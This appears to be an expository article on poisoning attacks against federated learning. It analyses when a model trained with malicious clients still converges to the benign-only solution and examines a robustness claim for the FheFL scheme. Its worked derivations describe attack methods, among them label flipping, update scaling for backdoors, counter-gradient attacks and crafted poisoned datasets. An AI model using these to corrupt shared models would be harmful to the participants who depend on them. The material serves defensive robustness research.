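# When a poisoned federated model converges to the benign-only solution

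## Federated training, client weights and what "the same solution" means

Federated learning is a machine-learning technique in which many participants train one shared model while each keeps its own training data. A central server coordinates the participants, or clients, which may be phones, sensors or companies. The server receives only the changes they propose to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), Google has used it to predict the next word on its Android keyboard, WeBank to predict credit risk, and a group of pharmaceutical companies to look for new drugs.

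The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot directly tell an honest update from a harmful one. An attacker who controls some clients can exploit this to poison (corrupt) the shared model. A natural baseline for measuring the damage is the benign-only solution, the model that the same training would reach with only the benign (honest) clients. Whether a poisoned run can still reach that model depends on how much weight the server gives the malicious clients and what those clients can send. It also depends on what "the same model" means, which is not obvious.

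### One round of federated averaging

A model consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters $w$. For each client $i$, a loss function $F_i(w)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does, on average, on that client's data. The gradient $\nabla F_i(w)$ is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard algorithm, repeats the following round:

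1. The server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client takes one or more steps downhill on its own loss and reports the result.
3. The server multiplies each client's update by that client's aggregation weight $p_i$, adds up the products and applies the sum to the model.

If all $n$ clients take part and each takes a single step on all its data, the round comes to

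$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, g_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1.$$

Here $g_i$ is the vector that client $i$ sends, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. For a benign client, $g_i = \nabla F_i(w_t)$. The server arrives at the same $w_{t+1}$ if each client applies its own step and the server averages the resulting models. McMahan and colleagues used this second form because it lets a client take many steps before it reports back. In their experiments, taking more steps between reports cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

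### Where the weights come from

The simplest choice is equal weights, $p_i = 1/n$. The original FedAvg instead weights clients by sample count, so a client with 3% of all the training examples gets a weight of 0.03. The weighted sum of the clients' losses then equals the average loss over the pooled data. *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2021) observes that such weights can greatly speed up convergence. It also points out that earlier work on malicious clients either ignored unequal amounts of data or assumed that the server knew the weights beforehand. That assumption is questionable because the server has no access to the clients' examples and so can't count them itself.

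A server can also base the weights on trust. In FLTrust, the scheme that Cao and colleagues propose, the server keeps a small clean dataset of its own and computes an update $g_0$ from it in every round. It then compares directions. If $c_i$ is the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, client $i$ gets the weight

$$p_i = \frac{\max(0, c_i)}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)},$$

and the server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ before it averages. An update that points 90 degrees or more away from the server's own counts for nothing. With two clients at angles of 0 and 60 degrees, the cosines are 1 and 0.5 and the weights 2/3 and 1/3 (own arithmetic).

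Other schemes also adjust the weights during training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights part of what the system learns, and *FheFL* (Rahulamathavan, Herath and colleagues, 2023) assigns new weights in each round while the updates stay encrypted. In every case, the malicious weight share $\alpha$ is the sum of the malicious clients' weights. If the weights are equal and $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, $\alpha$ is $f/n$. With trust scores, $\alpha$ can change from round to round and depends partly on what the malicious clients send.

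### Slopes, curvature and differences between clients

A loss with one parameter can illustrate the terms that proofs in this field rely on. The loss $F(w) = (w-3)^2$ is a parabola with its minimum at 3, and its gradient is $2(w-3)$. At $w=5$ the slope is 4, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ leads to 4.6 and the next one to 4.28. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance.

A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient cannot change faster than at a fixed rate: $\|\nabla F(v) - \nabla F(w)\| \le L\|v-w\|$ for all $v$ and $w$, where the bars denote the length of a vector. Smoothness limits how far the slope at one point can mislead a step of a given length. A loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, for some $\mu > 0$, if

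$$F(v) \ge F(w) + \nabla F(w)\cdot(v-w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|v-w\|^2.$$

In words, at every point $w$, a parabola of fixed curvature touches the loss and never rises above it. A strongly convex loss therefore has exactly one minimum. The parabolic loss above has $L = \mu = 2$. Li, Yang and colleagues note in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) that linear and logistic regression meet both conditions with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Neural networks in general do not meet them.

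Heterogeneity is the degree to which the benign clients' gradients differ. Suppose that one benign client has the loss $(w-1)^2$ and another $(w-5)^2$. Their average is $(w-3)^2 + 4$, with its minimum at 3. There the two gradients are $+4$ and $-4$. They cancel, so training stops at a model that suits neither client. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure heterogeneity with two constants, $G$ and $B$. Write $F_H$ for the average loss of the $h$ benign clients. The clients satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, at every $w$,

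$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2.$$

In the example, both clients' gradients deviate from the average by 4 at every parameter value, so the inequality holds with $G=4$ and $B=0$ (own arithmetic). Much of the earlier theory allowed only $B=0$. Allouah and colleagues show that this restriction can fail even for two clients doing least-squares regression with one parameter, whose gradients are $w$ and 0. The average squared deviation is $w^2/4$, which no fixed $G$ can bound for all $w$. With $B=1$ the inequality holds even for $G=0$, because the average gradient, $w/2$, grows along with the deviation.

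### What malicious clients can do

Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker can do. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars et al., 2025) defines the two standard models. In data poisoning, malicious clients follow the protocol but corrupt their local data before training begins. They may choose the corruption with full knowledge of how the benign clients' data are distributed. In an arbitrary-update attack, which the literature calls Byzantine, malicious clients may send any vector, collude, and adapt each message to everything the benign clients and the server have exchanged. A data-poisoning client still contributes the gradient of some fixed loss to the update formula, so we can define $F_M$, the average loss of the malicious clients. An arbitrary update need not come from any loss function.

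Anyone who can send arbitrary vectors can imitate data poisoning by computing a gradient on corrupted data and sending it. In personalised federated learning, each client ends up with its own model. For this setting, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can also turn every gradient attack into data poisoning, provided that the system learns accurately from enough honest data. The proof does not cover a single shared model.

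For a single model, data poisoning and arbitrary (Byzantine) updates have similar guarantees on the training loss, as earlier work found, but they differ on new data. Boudou and colleagues studied stability, which is how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one benign training example is replaced. For convex losses and a particular robust aggregation rule, data poisoning worsens stability by a term of order $f/(n-f)$. Arbitrary updates worsen it by at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once a third or more of the clients are malicious. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, these terms are 0.67 and 1.41 before constant factors (own arithmetic). They differ because a Byzantine client can watch for the replaced example and change its messages in response, whereas a data poisoner has to commit to a dataset beforehand.

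Attacks also differ in their goal. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the usual distinction between untargeted attacks, which lower the accuracy of the whole model, and targeted attacks, which cause errors on chosen inputs and leave the rest intact. Backdoors, which tie the error to a hidden trigger in the input, are targeted attacks. Rahulamathavan and colleagues associate targeted attacks with data poisoning and untargeted ones with manipulated updates, but a targeted attack can also manipulate updates. In the scaling attack, for instance, malicious clients train on examples that carry a trigger and then multiply their updates by a large factor so that averaging does not dilute them.

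### Five meanings of "the same solution"

Let $w_H$ be the final parameters of the benign-only run, and $w'$ those of the run with malicious clients. "The same solution" can mean at least five things.

| Meaning | Condition | What follows from it in general |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters | $w' = w_H$ | Same predictions, benign loss and accuracy; a zero benign gradient if $w_H$ has one |
| Same predictions | Both models give the same output on every input | Same accuracy, and the same benign loss if the loss depends only on outputs |
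| Same benign loss | $F_H(w') = F_H(w_H)$ | A zero benign gradient, if $w_H$ minimises $F_H$ |
| Small benign gradient | $\lVert\nabla F_H(w')\rVert$ is near zero | None of the others |
| Similar test accuracy | Both models make about as many errors on test data | None of the others |

Two models can both minimize the benign training loss and still make different predictions. Suppose a regression model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and every benign training example has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a correct answer of 1. The benign loss is then $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. The parameters $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give zero loss and zero gradient, but on a new input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0 (own arithmetic). If an attacker moved training from one of these points to the other, the benign training loss would still be zero.

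This loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, $\frac12\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 \ge \mu\,(F(w)-F^*)$, where $F^*$ is the lowest value of the loss, so a small gradient guarantees a loss close to the minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, show that strong convexity implies the inequality and that every flat point of a loss satisfying the inequality is a global minimum, though there may be many such points. Without the inequality, a small gradient does not even guarantee a low loss. Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep feed-forward networks have flat points that are not optimal.

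Strong convexity brings the first, third and fourth meanings together. If $F_H$ is $\mu$-strongly convex and $w_H$ is its minimum, then

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\|w'-w_H\|^2 \;\le\; F_H(w') - F_H(w_H) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\mu}\|\nabla F_H(w')\|^2 .$$

A zero gradient implies a zero loss gap, which implies identical parameters and therefore identical predictions. When the gradient or loss gap is small but not zero, how close the parameters must be depends heavily on the constant $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.01$, a gradient of length 0.1 still allows $w'$ to lie at a distance of 10 from $w_H$ (own arithmetic).

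Neural networks with equal loss can have very different parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate samples of 600 images of handwritten digits, starting from different random parameters. The networks reached nearly the same loss on the full training set, but averaging their parameters produced a much worse model than either. This could not happen with a convex loss, because the loss of the average would be no higher than that of the worse network. When both networks started from the same random parameters, the averaged model had a lower loss than either.

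Test accuracy is the loosest of the five standards and the one experiments usually report. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust with 60% malicious clients reached an error rate of 0.04 on handwritten digits, the same as FedAvg without an attack. This is good evidence that the model is usable, but two models with that error rate would each make 400 errors on a test set of 10,000 images and could disagree on as many as 800 (own arithmetic). A targeted attack is designed to cause such a difference. Theorists mostly use a stricter standard. Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm resilient if the gap in benign loss stays below a stated $\varepsilon$, and for non-convex losses they require only a small benign gradient.

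### The run to compare with

The experiment with FLTrust also compares two different aggregation rules, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the attackers. For example, if three benign clients have equal weights and the losses $w^2$, $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$, training ends at 2 when the server averages their gradients and at 1 when it takes the median gradient, a simple example of a robust aggregator (own arithmetic). The results differ even though neither run contains an attacker, so the comparison run must use the same rule as the poisoned one.

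It must also keep the benign clients' weights in the same proportion to each other. The two clients with minima at 1 and 5 meet at 3 under equal weights, but at 2 if the first has three times the weight of the second. For fixed weights, the natural way to remove the malicious clients is to divide each remaining weight by $1-\alpha$, which gives

$$F_H(w) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i\in H}p_i F_i(w)$$

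and reduces to the plain average when all weights are equal. Trust scores complicate this, because an attack that moves the model can also change the scores of the benign clients relative to each other.

The number of local steps also affects where training ends. Li and colleagues prove that FedAvg with a fixed learning rate and several local steps per round can end away from the minimum of the clients' joint loss even if all clients are honest. Take two equally weighted clients with the losses $\frac12w^2$ and $\frac32(w-4)^2$. With one local step per round, training ends at 3, the minimum of the average loss. With two local steps and $\eta=0.1$, it ends at about 2.91 (own arithmetic). An observer who used 3 as the benchmark would wrongly attribute this shift to an attacker.

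Suppose 100 clients take part, 80 benign and 20 malicious, each with a weight of 0.01, so that $\alpha = 0.2$. Twenty per cent is also the largest share of attackers that Rahulamathavan and colleagues allow for in FheFL, the scheme behind the claim that a benign majority of the weight is enough. Every client takes one local step per round, and the server takes the plain weighted average. In the comparison run, the 20 malicious clients are absent and each of the 80 benign clients has a weight of 1/80. In each round of the poisoned run, the server averages 80 honest gradients with 20 vectors that the attacker has shaped, either directly or by corrupting training data. The question is whether the parameters still converge to $w_H$.

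## How plain weighted averaging shifts the solution

If those 20 clients corrupt their data but otherwise follow the protocol, the parameters almost never converge to $w_H$. Each malicious client still sends the gradient of a fixed loss, so the server's average splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\nabla F_i(w) = (1-\alpha)\nabla F_H(w)+\alpha\nabla F_M(w), \qquad F_M(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i\in M}p_iF_i(w).$$

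The right-hand side is the gradient of a single function, the mixed objective

$$F_\alpha(w)=(1-\alpha)F_H(w)+\alpha F_M(w).$$

With fixed weights and one local step per round, the server therefore runs ordinary gradient descent on $F_\alpha$. If $F_\alpha$ is smooth and strongly convex and the learning rate is small enough, training converges to its minimum, $w_\alpha$. The attack succeeds to the extent that $w_\alpha$ differs from $w_H$.

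### How far the minimum moves

Suppose the model has one parameter, the benign loss is $F_H(w)=\frac12w^2$ and the malicious loss is $F_M(w)=\frac c2(w-1)^2$. The benign clients want the parameter at 0 and the malicious ones want it at 1. The constant $c$ is the curvature of the malicious loss, or how hard the malicious clients pull for a given distance from their goal. Setting the slope of the mixed objective to zero gives

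$$(1-\alpha)w+\alpha c(w-1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_\alpha=\frac{\alpha c}{1-\alpha+\alpha c}.$$

| Malicious weight share $\alpha$ | Final parameter, $c=1$ | Final parameter, $c=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

This paragraph uses my own arithmetic. The shift grows continuously from zero as $\alpha$ increases, with no threshold at $\alpha=0.5$, so a benign majority makes the shift smaller but does not remove it. Half the weight does not generally give half the influence. The parameter reaches the midpoint between the two goals when $\alpha=1/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 for $c=1$, 0.2 for $c=4$ and 0.01 for $c=99$.

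A malicious client can raise $c$ just by choosing its data. In least-squares regression with one parameter, an example with input $x$ and target $y$ contributes the loss $\frac12(xw-y)^2$. A benign example with $x=1$ and $y=0$ gives the benign loss above. A poisoned example with $x=2$ and $y=2$ gives $\frac12(2w-2)^2$, which is the malicious loss with $c=4$.

For models with many parameters there is a general bound. Assume that $F_\alpha$ is $\mu$-strongly convex. The benign gradient is zero at $w_H$, so only the malicious part of the mixed gradient remains there:

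$$\nabla F_\alpha(w_H)=\alpha\nabla F_M(w_H).$$

At $w_\alpha$ the mixed gradient is zero. Strong convexity implies that the gradients at two points differ by at least $\mu$ times the distance between the points, so

$$\mu\,\|w_\alpha-w_H\|\;\le\;\|\nabla F_\alpha(w_H)-\nabla F_\alpha(w_\alpha)\|\;=\;\alpha\,\|\nabla F_M(w_H)\|.$$

Dividing by $\mu$ gives the bound on the shift. If $F_\alpha$ is also $L$-smooth, the same two gradients differ by at most $L$ times the distance, and that yields a lower bound too:

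$$\frac{\alpha}{L}\|\nabla F_M(w_H)\|\;\le\;\|w_\alpha-w_H\|\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{\mu}\|\nabla F_M(w_H)\|.$$

In the one-parameter example, $\mu$ and $L$ both equal $1-\alpha+\alpha c$ and the malicious gradient at 0 has length $c$, so both bounds equal the exact answer. For $\alpha=0.2$ and $c=4$, this is $0.8/1.6=0.5$ (own arithmetic).

The constant $\mu$ depends on the mixed objective, which the attacker partly controls. If we know only that $F_H$ is $\mu_H$-strongly convex and that $F_M$ is convex, then $F_\alpha$ is at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_H$-strongly convex, and the factor multiplying the malicious gradient becomes $\alpha/((1-\alpha)\mu_H)$. This factor also rises continuously, from $0.25/\mu_H$ at $\alpha = 0.2$ to $1/\mu_H$ at $\alpha = 0.5$.

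Convexity matters less if we ask only for a small benign gradient. At any flat point of the mixed objective, rearranging $\nabla F_\alpha(w)=0$ gives

$$\nabla F_H(w)=-\alpha\,\bigl(\nabla F_M(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\bigr).$$

If the malicious and benign gradients never differ by more than some constant $A$, the squared benign gradient is at most $\alpha^2A^2$ wherever training settles. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this order for a more realistic algorithm, in which clients sample training examples at random and send a running average of their gradients. The theorem assumes equal weights and an attacker who changes only training labels, and it covers every malicious share from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For robust aggregators, by contrast, the paper shows that no rule can guarantee an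 output within a fixed multiple of the benign vectors' spread once half the clients are malicious.

The bound is useful only if $A$ is finite. Peng and colleagues prove that it is for softmax regression, a linear classifier that assigns a probability to each class. A wrong label changes the error on each class by at most 1, so it can't make the gradient arbitrarily large. In least-squares regression, however, the answer $y$ can be any number, and the gradient grows with it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to networks without a server in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They therefore warn that the assumption of a finite $A$ fails for data poisoning in general.

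The 2024 paper also includes experiments in which one of ten clients relabelled every handwritten digit $b$ as $9-b$. When the images were spread randomly over the clients, a softmax classifier trained with plain averaging was noticeably less accurate than those trained with the robust rules, which stayed close to the attack-free run. When each client held images of a single digit, every rule fell short of the attack-free run, but plain averaging did best.

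### When the shift disappears

For a fixed positive $\alpha$, the two-sided bound implies that training recovers $w_H$ exactly if and only if the malicious gradient vanishes at the benign optimum, $\nabla F_M(w_H)=0$. This can happen by accident. If every benign example fits a linear model perfectly, a client that distorts its inputs but labels them with that model's outputs also has zero loss at $w_H$. Such a client changes how fast training converges but not the solution it reaches. The gradients of several malicious clients can also cancel at $w_H$, since only their weighted average affects the solution. An attacker who wants to move the model will avoid both situations.

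The other way is to let the malicious weight fade during training. Write $\alpha_t$ for the malicious share in round $t$ and $m_t$ for the weighted average of the vectors that the malicious clients send. Suppose that $F_H$ is $\mu$-strongly convex and $L$-smooth, that $\eta\le1/L$, and that $m_t$ is never longer than some constant $D$. For now, the benign clients keep the same weights relative to each other as in the benign-only run. The update is then

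$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta(1-\alpha_t)\nabla F_H(w_t)-\eta\alpha_tm_t.$$

Let $d_t=\|w_t-w_H\|$ be the remaining distance. A step of size $s\le1/L$ along the benign gradient multiplies this distance by at most $1-s\mu$. The malicious part can add at most $\eta\alpha_tD$. Together,

$$d_{t+1}\;\le\;\bigl(1-\eta\mu(1-\alpha_t)\bigr)\,d_t+\eta\alpha_tD.$$

Now choose any small $\varepsilon>0$. If $\alpha_t$ tends to zero, it stays below $\varepsilon$ from some round onwards. After that round, the distance shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each time and grows by at most $\eta\varepsilon D$. These effects balance at

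$$\frac{\varepsilon D}{\mu(1-\varepsilon)},$$

so $d_t$ eventually falls to this level or arbitrarily close to it. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, $d_t$ tends to zero, which is exact recovery (own arithmetic). Damage from early rounds does no lasting harm, because later benign steps shrink it again and again.

In the example with $c=1$, a malicious share that stays at 0.05 leaves the parameter at 0.05 forever. If the share instead starts at 0.2 and halves every 100 rounds, with $\eta=0.1$, the parameter is about 0.107 after 100 rounds and 0.0002 after 1,000 (own arithmetic). A scheme that reassigns weights every round, as FheFL does with its non-poisoning rate, can therefore recover $w_H$ in this way only if it drives the malicious share towards zero, not merely below one half.

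Results on gradient descent with errors follow the same pattern. Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar (2016), in *Analysis of gradient descent methods with non-diminishing, bounded errors*, show that the method converges to the set of minima if the errors shrink to zero, but only to a neighbourhood of that set if the errors stay bounded. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, *Convergence Rates of Inexact Proximal-Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization* (2011) proves that the usual convergence rate still holds if the lengths of the errors have a finite sum. That result concerns the value of the loss, and the parameters need not converge to any particular point, because a loss with flat directions can have many minima.

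The proof needs the length limit $D$ because the product $\alpha_t\|m_t\|$ must fade to zero, and without a limit, a client whose weight falls as $1/t$ could keep that product constant by sending vectors of length $t$. A server can enforce the limit by shortening every vector longer than $D$. The proof doesn't use the assumption that $m_t$ is the gradient of some loss, so with this limit it also covers malicious clients that send arbitrary vectors.

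Driving out the malicious weight is still not sufficient if the scheme also disturbs the balance among benign clients. Let $q_{i,t}=p_{i,t}/(1-\alpha_t)$ be client $i$'s share of the benign weight in round $t$, and $r_i$ its share in the benign-only run. The benign part of the update then contains an extra error

$$e_t=\sum_{i\in H}(q_{i,t}-r_i)\,\nabla F_i(w_t)=\sum_{i\in H}(q_{i,t}-r_i)\bigl(\nabla F_i(w_t)-\nabla F_H(w_t)\bigr).$$

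The two forms are equal because both sets of shares sum to one. If all benign clients have the same gradient, the error is zero whatever the weights. Otherwise, the proof requires each $q_{i,t}$ to tend to $r_i$. A defence that removes every attacker can therefore still fail to converge to $w_H$. In the example with two benign clients, unequal weights move the solution from 3 to 2.

*Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) studies this kind of error without any attackers. The participating clients do not represent the population the model should serve, for example because older phones cannot join, and the server reweights them to try to correct for this. If the corrected weights have a relative error of at most $\epsilon_w$ and the loss is strongly convex, the bound on the excess loss contains a term of order $\epsilon_w^2G^2/\mu$ that does not shrink with further training. In the two-client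 example, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4 instead of 1/2 each, so $\epsilon_w=0.5$. With $G=4$ and $\mu=2$, the term is 2 before constant factors, and the actual excess loss is 1 (own arithmetic). A defence that treats an unusual client as suspicious can cause the same error, since that client may be the only honest source of a certain kind of data.

### A single client that can send anything

Everything so far relied on some limit on what malicious clients send, whether a fixed loss or a maximum length. Without one, a single client with any fixed positive weight controls the average completely. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this for every rule that multiplies the clients' vectors by fixed non-zero numbers and adds them up. Suppose the attacker is client $n$ and wants the server to compute some vector $U$. It sends

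$$g_n=\frac{1}{p_n}\Bigl(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}p_ig_i\Bigr).$$

When the server multiplies this vector by $p_n$ and adds the other clients' contributions, those contributions cancel and $U$ remains. Suppose there are 100 clients with equal weights, and 99 of them honestly send the gradient 1. The last client can reverse the direction of training by sending $-199$, which makes the average $(99-199)/100=-1$ (own arithmetic), even though the benign clients hold 99% of the weight. An attacker could also gain weight by reporting an inflated sample count, but here a larger weight only lets it send a shorter vector.

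Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what everyone else sends in the current round. Critics of the Byzantine model often object to this seemingly demanding assumption. The counter-gradient attack, which Farhadkhani and colleagues describe in their 2022 work on the equivalence between data poisoning and gradient attacks, needs much less information. Every client receives the model at the start of each round, so a malicious client can use the last two models and the learning rate to work out what the others contributed in the previous round. It then assumes that they will contribute the same again and sends the vector that would take the model straight to the attacker's target.

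Their proof concerns personalised learning, but the calculation also works for the plain weighted average. Let $S_t$ be the benign clients' weighted sum of gradients in round $t$, and let the attacker aim for the parameters $v$ using last round's sum $S_{t-1}$. After the update, the remaining error is

$$w_{t+1}-v=-\eta\,(S_t-S_{t-1}).$$

Only the change in the benign gradients since the previous round remains, and it shrinks as the model settles. Suppose the benign loss is $\frac12w^2$, which pulls the parameter towards 0, and the benign clients have 99% of the weight in every round. The attacker has the other 1%, the learning rate is 0.1 and the target is 10. The parameter starts at 0, where the benign gradients are zero, and takes the values 10, 9.01, 10.10, 9.89 and 10.02 in the first five rounds (own arithmetic).

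### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

Once the model in this example has settled at 10, the attacker sends almost the same gradient every round, $-990$. A client that follows the protocol can cause the same shift with one absurd training example. A least-squares client whose only example is $x=1$ and $y=1000$ has the gradient $w-1000$, which is also $-990$ at $w=10$. With this client, the mixed objective has its minimum where $0.99w+0.01(w-1000)=0$, which is at exactly 10 (own arithmetic).

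Farhadkhani and colleagues turn this observation into a general theorem for personalised federated learning. A shared model $\rho$ ties the clients' own parameters $\theta_i$ together through a penalty for the distance between $\rho$ and each $\theta_i$. The system minimises the sum of all local losses and all penalties. In each round, the clients send the gradient of their penalty with respect to $\rho$, and the server adds these up and takes a step. The proof that a gradient attack has an equivalent dataset goes through an intermediate attack, in which the client reports as if it had a fixed, made-up local model:

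1. Start with a gradient attack whose vectors converge to some limit $g_\infty$ and which brings the shared model to the target $v$.
2. Find local parameters $\theta$ for which an honest report at $v$ would be $g_\infty$, at least approximately. If the penalty is $\lambda\|\rho-\theta\|^2$, its gradient at $v$ is $2\lambda(v-\theta)$, so the solution is $\theta=v-g_\infty/(2\lambda)$.
3. Generate many inputs and label them the way a model with parameters $\theta$ would. Training on enough such data produces a local model close to $\theta$.
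4. Follow the protocol with this dataset. The shared model ends as close to $v$ as the attacker wishes.

The third step depends on a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC\* learning (from "probably approximately correct"). A system has this property if any client that supplies enough honest data ends up, with high probability, close to its preferred local model, whatever data the other clients hold. They prove this for linear and logistic regression. The property seems desirable, since honest clients would otherwise have little reason to take part, but it also gives an attacker a reliable way to plant a made-up preference.

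The theorem also assumes convex local losses, a constant learning rate, one of several listed penalties and an attack that converges. It therefore gives no equivalent dataset for clients that keep changing their vectors to stop the model from settling. Neural networks generally fall outside the theorem too. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes, so "the parameters a client prefers" has no clear meaning. The theory does apply if all layers except the last are fixed and the last performs linear regression or classification.

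The amount of data the attack needs varies. For linear regression with the squared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single poisoned example can move the shared model anywhere. But with $n$ clients, the length of that example's input vector grows in proportion to $n$ and its label in proportion to $n^2$, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid such checks by spreading the effect over roughly $n^2$ examples of ordinary size. On images of handwritten digits, 2,000 poisoned examples were effective against 60,000 honest ones.

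In their experiments with the counter-gradient attack, one attacker faced ten honest clients, each with 6,000 digit images, and tried to make the model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance but failed when it was the distance itself. The gradient of the distance penalty has a length of at most $\lambda$, and the server can ignore any longer gradient, which limits each client's influence on the shared model.

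Because of the equivalence, known limits on Byzantine learning also apply to poisoned data. Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, and consider any personalised algorithm that guarantees the shared model's distance from the average of the honest clients' preferred models is at most $C$ times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that $C$ must be at least $f/(n-f)$, even if the attackers can only choose their data. For 20 malicious clients out of 100, the lower bound is 0.25.

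Under plain averaging of a single shared model, poisoned data can do much less damage than arbitrary vectors, at least when the data limit the size of a gradient. A label flipper in softmax regression has a bounded effect, while a client that sends arbitrary vectors has an unbounded one. Better algorithms remove most of this difference. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, consider smooth losses that satisfy the PL inequality and benign clients whose heterogeneity is at most $G$ (with $B=0$). They prove that if $f<n/2$ clients have freely poisoned data, no gradient-based method of the usual kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of $\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$. They also prove that a method built on the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter's gradient before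 averaging, achieves an excess loss of that order even if those $f$ clients send arbitrary vectors.

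## The claim that a benign majority of weight is enough

The lower bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues shows that exact recovery cannot be guaranteed in general when benign clients' data differ. Rahulamathavan and colleagues nevertheless promise it for FheFL. In an earlier version of their paper, they claim that if benign users outnumber malicious ones, training converges to a model that is "the same as the benign users' only model". This claim became Corollary 3 in the October 2024 revision, where Corollary 4 concerns when benign clients hold more of the aggregation weight than malicious ones. Together, the corollaries amount to the claim that a benign majority of the weight is enough for exact recovery.

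The paper is a preprint. The Loughborough University London profile page of Charuka Herath, one of the paper's authors, lists it as submitted to *IEEE Transactions on AI*.

### How FheFL sets the weights

In each round the server selects $n$ clients, and each sends the gradient $g_u$ of the loss on its own data. Let $d_u=\|g_u\|^2$ be the squared length of client $u$'s gradient, and let $D$ now stand for the sum of these squared lengths over all $n$ clients. The client's weight, which the paper calls its non-poisoning rate, is

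$$p_u=\frac{1}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{d_u}{D}\right).$$

The factor $1/(n-1)$ makes the weights sum to one. Suppose eight of ten clients send gradients with squared length 1 and the other two send gradients with squared length 4. Then $D=16$, each of the eight gets weight $\frac19\cdot\frac{15}{16}\approx0.104$, and each of the two gets $\frac19\cdot\frac{12}{16}\approx0.083$. Together, the two have 0.167 of the weight instead of the 0.2 they would have under plain averaging (own arithmetic).

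Rahulamathavan and colleagues assume that a poisoned update usually lies far from the previous global model, a distance they measure by the length of the gradient. They acknowledge that a client with new but legitimate data can also send a long gradient, so the rule reduces a suspicious client's weight instead of removing the client.

The rule suits encrypted aggregation because the server can compute $d_u$ by multiplying an encrypted gradient with itself, and it needs to decrypt only the total $D$ and the final weighted sum. A median would require the server to compare encrypted numbers, which the paper describes as computationally infeasible.

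Measuring updates by length is not unusual. *On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) describes a class of robust aggregators that evaluate an update by its distance from some reference. One of these, RoFL, uses only the update's length. FheFL also measures the length and converts it into a weight.

### The argument for exact recovery

The earlier version of the paper argues for the claim in five steps:

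1. Imagine one run in which every client is benign and another in which every client is malicious and flips the labels of a few classes. Both runs converge, but to different models, $g_b$ and $g_m$.
2. In a real run, a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. The aggregated model after round $i$ is then $(1-\alpha)g_b^i+\alpha g_m^i$, which lies closer to the benign model if $\alpha$ is small.
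3. The non-poisoning rates $p_b$ and $p_m$ of benign and malicious clients change this to $p_b(1-\alpha)g_b^i+p_m\alpha g_m^i$.
4. Because most clients are benign, the aggregated model moves further from the malicious model in every round. The malicious clients' distances therefore grow and their weights fall.
5. In the limit $p_b$ is 1 and $p_m$ is 0. What remains is $(1-\alpha)g_b$, which is parallel to the benign-only model.

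The intuition behind the fourth step is reasonable. As the model approaches the benign-only solution, benign clients have less to correct and send shorter gradients, while malicious clients send long ones because their objective still requires a large change. A weight that decreases with gradient length should then increasingly favour the benign clients.

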